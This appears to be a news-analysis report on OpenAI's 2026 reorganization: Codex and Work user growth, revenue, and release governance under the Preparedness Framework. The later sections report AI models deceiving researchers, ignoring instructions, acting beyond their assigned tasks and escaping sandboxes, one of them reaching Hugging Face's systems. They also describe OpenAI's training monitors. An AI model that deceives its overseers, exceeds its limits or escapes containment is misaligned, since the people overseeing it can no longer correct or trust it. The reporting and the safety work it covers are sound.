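Within 48 hours of the launch, traffic was about twice its earlier peak, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Altman warned users to expect some disruption. On 12 July Sottiaux said his team had responded by making the software more efficient, which gave each subscriber about 10 percent more capacity. The team had also reduced the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, because the larger size had caused unexpected billing problems. With a smaller window, the harness has to shorten a long task's history sooner.

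At the same time, OpenAI was encouraging people to use Codex and Work more. When the products reached six million users, the company reset subscribers' allowances and temporarily removed the five-hour usage cap for Plus, Business and Pro customers. More resets followed at seven, eight and nine million, according to 凤凰网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026). OpenAI also offered $100 in Codex credits to each of the first 10,000 people who explained what they liked about GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for paying users, or why they had switched to it.

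Anthropic responded in kind, resetting Claude's limits on the evening of OpenAI's launch and extending a trial of its Fable 5 model. Both companies were paying to keep people using their agents in the weeks when new habits might form.

The giveaway was consistent with OpenAI's decision to close Sora, which was meant to free chips for agents. But it makes the July figures harder to interpret. Altman said use of the agents had grown 2.5-fold in a week, while the number of users rose by perhaps 60 percent. People were doing more with the product partly because OpenAI had loosened its usage limits.

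### Complaints from users

Theo Browne, who created the T3 Stack programming toolkit, wrote on X the day after the launch that turning Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app was a terrible idea. Sottiaux replied that the team would keep improving the app and had many updates for developers on the way. He also said that it was worth trying to build one interface for AGI.

Other users could not tell which mode to open. Codex was officially for programming, and Work was for research, documents and other office tasks, but both could read files, use tools and carry out long jobs. Before July, people had used Codex for all of these tasks. Some users accused OpenAI of copying Anthropic's division between Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and others disliked that the new app had reduced chat to a small tab.

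These complaints were reasonable, because OpenAI had promised to simplify its products and then added another mode. On 14 July it let users search their old chats, projects, images and documents from one sidebar. This helped them find earlier work but didn't help them choose where to start. Users still had to learn a distinction that the shared technology was supposed to make unnecessary, even if separate screens suit programmers and office workers.

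### Five million and forty million

Codex had over five million weekly users on 2 June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), up from over three million in April. About 20 percent of the June users were knowledge workers, such as analysts and marketers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

After the launch, OpenAI published a single user count for Codex and Work combined. It reached ten million on 21 July, according to 鲍's *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*. 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported that the company gave a figure of more than 35 million at its developer conference in late September.

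| Date in 2026 | Users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Over 3 million a week | Codex |
| 2 June | Over 5 million a week | Codex |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and Work |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and Work |
| Late September | Over 35 million a week | Codex and Work |
| Mid-October | Over 40 million a week | Codex and Work |

OpenAI has not said how many of the 40 million people used each product, and Work did not exist in June, so the eightfold increase between June and October does not measure Codex's growth. Codex would have doubled to ten million users if 30 million people used only Work, but it would have shrunk if 36 million did. Codex could have shrunk because OpenAI designed Work for the same office tasks that more than a million people had been doing in Codex.

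The meaning of "active" is also uncertain. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI did not explain in July what someone had to do to count as an active user, or over what period. A person who tried Work once might count the same as a programmer who ran Codex all day. The article adds that nobody outside the company could tell how many users had moved over from the old Codex app.

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in late September. The number of people using Codex or Work was about 3 percent of that, compared with roughly half a percent for Codex alone in June. Even allowing for the different definitions, agents had reached many more people, but they were still far from what Brockman had called ChatGPT scale.

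Better evidence would show what people do with agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10 percent of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week. The share of individual users who set at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. Most of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, cautioned that every metric in the study came from the company. The study ended before Work appeared, so it cannot show whether the new users took up equally demanding tasks.

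### Revenue, losses and the missing $20 billion

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Business revenue doubled over the same period, and businesses and consumers each supplied about half of the third-quarter total, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (凤凰网, 2026). Those figures imply that business customers accounted for roughly 75% of the growth. In August, OpenAI had expected them to reach half of revenue only by the end of the year, Axios reported.

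OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that pay included, the quarter's loss was $13.5 billion.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
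| Growth from the second quarter | Almost 50 percent | About 47 percent |
| Growth in the previous quarter | 18 percent | 144 percent |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109 percent | 15 percent |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion, including share pay | $567 million |

OpenAI was therefore growing about as fast as Anthropic again, after falling well behind in the spring. But it was losing vastly more money.

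The revenue figures are not fully comparable because only Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners in full, a difference Dresser raised in April. This also explains why OpenAI's annualized revenue seemed to fall from $70 billion to $50 billion in the autumn, although sales had not dropped. According to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), the higher number, widely reported in September, came from information OpenAI had shared with investors who wanted a figure calculated by Anthropic's method, the same one Dresser had criticized.

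If Anthropic's method raises OpenAI's annualized revenue by 40 percent, a rough adjustment would raise OpenAI's third-quarter revenue from $10 billion to about $14 billion. Anthropic would still be ahead, but the gap would shrink by more than half.

Annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, around 20 percent below OpenAI's internal target, which implies a target of about $62 billion. If that pace holds through December, OpenAI will take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25 percent more than in the third. Quarterly revenue would grow even though the annualized figure is flat, because sales were lower earlier in the third quarter.

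The company told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" and that advertising was expanding quickly. This year it expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in. A person familiar with its finances put its reserves at $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate.

### Who or what deserves the credit?

The app is the strongest argument for the reorganization. To release it, OpenAI had to change ChatGPT, Codex and the browser together, retire Atlas and relegate the old ChatGPT app to "Classic" status. A separate head of ChatGPT would have had good reason to resist some of this. Sottiaux was responsible for both ChatGPT and Codex, so he could settle such disputes himself. Still, Brockman had been overseeing the product overhaul since March, so OpenAI might have finished the same app a little later under the old structure.

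The cause of the growth in users is much harder to identify, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the merged app and Work on the same day and loosened the usage limits three days later. Some observers credited the model, while others pointed out that OpenAI had pushed existing users into the new app.

Codex was also growing quickly before the merger. Johnston and colleagues found that its number of active users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. At that pace, Codex would have grown from five million users in early June to about 17 million by mid-October without the merger. The combined count was more than twice that, so Work probably attracted a new audience, but that projection holds only if Codex could have kept growing at its early rate.

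The link to revenue is weaker still. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, credits competitive models, "aggressive price cuts" and a greater focus on agents. Only the last has much to do with the reorganization. According to 金融界, demand for recent models, including one for images, also raised API revenue. Companies that buy models through the API do not need the new desktop app. Thompson notes that OpenAI announced another model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, which was early enough to affect the last month of the quarter.

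Advertising also grew, reaching $1 billion in annualized revenue by August, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is only about 2 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and the advertising business began before the reorganization.

The autumn slowdown weakens any claim that the new structure drove sales, since Brockman and Sottiaux were in charge both when revenue jumped and when it stalled. The Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model in November, so it can explain only part of the two-month pause. Landymore reports that insiders also said existing customers had not increased their spending.

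One early tester quoted by Forlini "genuinely hated" some aspects of GPT-6.2 and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. The same tester was enthusiastic about OpenAI's computer use feature, which the merged app had made available to ordinary ChatGPT users. One opinion proves little, but customers may like the app and still leave because they prefer a rival's model, and a product organization cannot solve that problem alone.

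## What did the changes mean for safety decisions at OpenAI?

The May reorganization did not formally change who decides whether OpenAI releases a model. Under the company's written rules, Altman or someone he designates makes that decision, and the published parts of Brockman's memo do not mention it. A separate change in July, which put the safety teams under a research executive, had more effect on how safety concerns reach the company's leaders. Since then, OpenAI has slowed work on one model and shelved another for safety reasons. Those decisions are evidence against the fear that Brockman's growing power would keep objections from being heard, but they are not conclusive, because the internal group that reviews the risks can only advise.

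### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these categories needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

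Suppose a new model is good at breaking into computers. OpenAI runs automated tests and collects the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. If the group judges that the model has crossed a threshold, it reviews a second report listing the ways the model could cause severe harm and the protections against each. It can then recommend a release, more testing or stronger protections. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone he designates.

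| Body | Role | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews the tests and safeguards, and makes a recommendation | No |
| Altman or his designate | Makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk | Yes |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Reviews decisions and can demand reports | Only through the board |
| Board | Can reverse a decision or order a different course | Yes |

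The advisory group is weaker than its place in the process suggests. Management appoints its members and chair, the members serve one year at a time, and management can decide without the group. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board has real power only if it chooses to use it, and Field of The Verge described the board's members as supporters of Altman.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

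As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the May memo changed none of this. Thirteen days later, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. For details of how OpenAI decides on releases, the new framework refers readers to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework that was in force before May. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

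The legal document does cover smaller disasters, since it defines systemic risk to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The document also gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary an oversight role for Europe. These rules limit both Brockman and Altman, although OpenAI still does most of the assessment itself.

The reorganization could still affect safety decisions in one way, because the word "designate" allows Altman to hand release decisions to Brockman. The head of products would then decide when his own products were safe enough to launch. There is no published report that Altman has done this, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce it if he does.

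### Safety moves under research

When Altman created Simo's job in May 2025, he kept control of the Safety Systems group. In July 2026, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Glaese became vice president of research and safety. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

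Chen wrote in his memo that the reason was faster model training and more frequent releases, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. In a statement to WIRED, he said that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

His argument has merit. A team that examines a model only when it is ready for release can do little besides delay the release, whereas a team involved in training can change how the model behaves. It can also deal with dangers that arise before customers have access.

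The drawback is that the head of safety systems now reports to an executive who is also responsible for research. If Jain thinks a training run should stop, her manager may have reasons to want it finished. She also appears to have at least one more manager between her and Altman than her predecessor had under the 2025 arrangement. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead.

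The July change tied the safety teams to the largest part of the company that Brockman does not run, and it did not give him control of safety.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed models for catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. The two accounts could both be partly right if OpenAI moved some of the staff and kept a smaller team under the old name. The answer matters because the quality of the advisory group's work depends on the tests it receives.

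### Four departures

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff in the week of the July reorganization that he was leaving. He had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and had run the group since 2024. His work included alignment and testing for dangerous abilities. Chen thanked him publicly. The reports of his exit do not include a reason from Heidecke.

Three others left around the same time, according to Axios. Sandhini Agarwal, who previously led AI safety teams, left in July. Joshua Achiam was OpenAI's chief futurist and, before that, its head of mission alignment. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, the Financial Times reported in August. Axios gives no reason for any of the departures.

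The four left during a reorganization of safety and a serious security incident, but without statements from them, the timing is weak evidence that they left in protest. Several of OpenAI's business executives also left that summer, some for health reasons and some because Brockman wanted them out. The loss of experience is easier to establish. Heidecke had been at OpenAI for five years, and the company had not yet found a permanent replacement when he left, although Jain had already been leading safety teams.

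### From the summer incident to Astra

That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model got out of its testing environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Separately, OpenAI was testing Astra, which it launched in September. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

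OpenAI next stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reported that the company was shifting resources toward safety.

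OpenAI also changed who can interrupt training. Automated detectors now monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems for examination. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The Safety Advisory Group has no comparable power over releases.

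OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. The company accepted this while it was short of compute. In September it stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

The precautions delayed Astra only briefly. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. Given the right tools, it could find new vulnerabilities in many hardened systems and devise attacks on them without a person directing each step. OpenAI announced Astra's launch two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning.

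Whether this followed the framework depends on how strictly one reads it. The 2025 text calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But some training and testing of Astra continued under the new security rules, and the company was still planning the update eleven days after its warning. Constantin (2026) reported on the update in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

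OpenAI wrote the new rules itself, for a model it was already preparing to sell, though it could argue that they were the safeguards the framework called for. The framework provides for outside testing only when OpenAI judges it warranted and available.

### Does Brockman's position weaken safety objections?

Brockman now answers for OpenAI's products, data centers and sales, responsibilities that several people used to share. The worry is that safety objections may now carry less weight, because he gains when models come out quickly.

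Brockman has run all three areas since July. If Jain had wanted another month of tests on a model at the start of the year, Altman would have heard the case for launching from Simo and the case about chips from Brockman. Now Brockman can present the launch date, the promises to customers and the chip schedule as a single position. Altman may find that harder to resist than separate requests from two executives who might have disagreed.

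But Altman still makes the decision, and the safety teams do not report to Brockman. Brockman's more practical influence may come from compute. The framework makes the chief executive or his designate responsible for providing resources for safety work, and Brockman runs the organization that supplies the chips. A safety team could win an argument about monitoring and still have to wait for the compute to do it. There is no evidence that this has happened. In August, OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work into its secured research environments before other work.

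Brockman's large stake in OpenAI also gives him a reason to want fast releases, and a source told Axios that he hopes to build a team that will take OpenAI past Anthropic among business customers. Thompson called him "the face" of the Astra announcement.

The conflict is sharper in cybersecurity because a model that finds flaws for a bank's security team can also find them for a thief. A commercial push into cybersecurity would mean selling the kind of ability that took Astra over the Critical threshold. Rajic, the sales chief Brockman chose, came from a cybersecurity company. In November, a headline in The Information described Brockman pushing OpenAI toward cybersecurity "and a Showdown Over AI Safety". The headline is evidence of a dispute, but it doesn't establish who opposed him, what they wanted or how OpenAI resolved it.

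Brockman's large stake could also favor caution, however, because a disaster caused by an OpenAI model could cost him billions. Business customers also want agents that stay within their permissions, and Sottiaux had named trust as the main obstacle to selling to them. The pressure for speed did not begin with Brockman. Chen was describing faster training and shorter release cycles the week Simo resigned, and Simo had also wanted OpenAI to move quickly.

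Brockman has more influence than any product chief before him and a strong reason to use it. Whether safety objections now fail depends on what OpenAI does when safety and a launch date conflict, and the best test of that so far came in September.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

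On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

The strongest evidence against the worry is that OpenAI gave up a major launch after Brockman had been running products, data centers and sales for more than two months. It had no other Astra model ready for October. Revenue was roughly flat in the two months that followed, and the lack of a new model may have contributed.

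The decision also went further than the 2025 framework clearly required. The framework treats a model's tendency to undermine its safeguards as a subject for research and sets no High or Critical threshold for it. OpenAI seems to have applied the stricter standard it announced in August, when it said it would require more evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

The case is less conclusive about Brockman himself. There is no published account of who made the decision or whether he supported it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back an agent that deceives people and exceeds its authority, since few companies would give it access to their files. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and only the safety staff wanted to hold back.

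Outsiders would have trouble telling when management had overruled the advisory group. The framework requires OpenAI to record the group's reasoning internally and to publish its own reasons for major releases, but not to disclose when this happens. The public is therefore more likely to hear about a shelved model than about an objection that failed.

OpenAI has since tried to make its stricter approach permanent. On the day it confirmed the shelving, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. For example, the developer would have to explain why a model could not escape during training and support the explanation with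 test results. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that AI may not allow the same rigor as those fields.

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter safety requirements were slowing releases. The shelved model and the August pauses support this. Even with these delays, OpenAI released models very quickly, launching GPT-6 Astra, smaller GPT-6 models and GPT-6.2 Astra between early September and the end of November.

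### Brockman's call for limits

Brockman has discussed safety in public several times since the summer incident. In an interview recorded before the Astra announcement, he and Thompson talked about OpenAI's commitment to alignment and debated whether the company had taken security seriously before the incident.

He made his most specific proposal with Altman on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each one, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control.

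They suggested perplexity as a common measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's scores.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had paused in August because of the risks.

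Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out larger gaps in the proposal. It does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so for now it commits Brockman to very little. It also depends on rivals agreeing. Altman had already sought their agreement in September, when he discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting.

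There is a good argument for asking rivals to join, because a company that stops alone can lose customers to one that does not, and shared limits would reduce that loss. The post says OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, "at a real competitive cost". Shared limits would also reduce the conflict in Brockman's job, because a delay would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage if Anthropic and Google had to meet the same conditions.

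Until such an agreement exists, OpenAI's own rules matter more than Brockman's stated views. He has signed a promise to give up superintelligence rather than human control, but the Safety Advisory Group still cannot block the release of a model.
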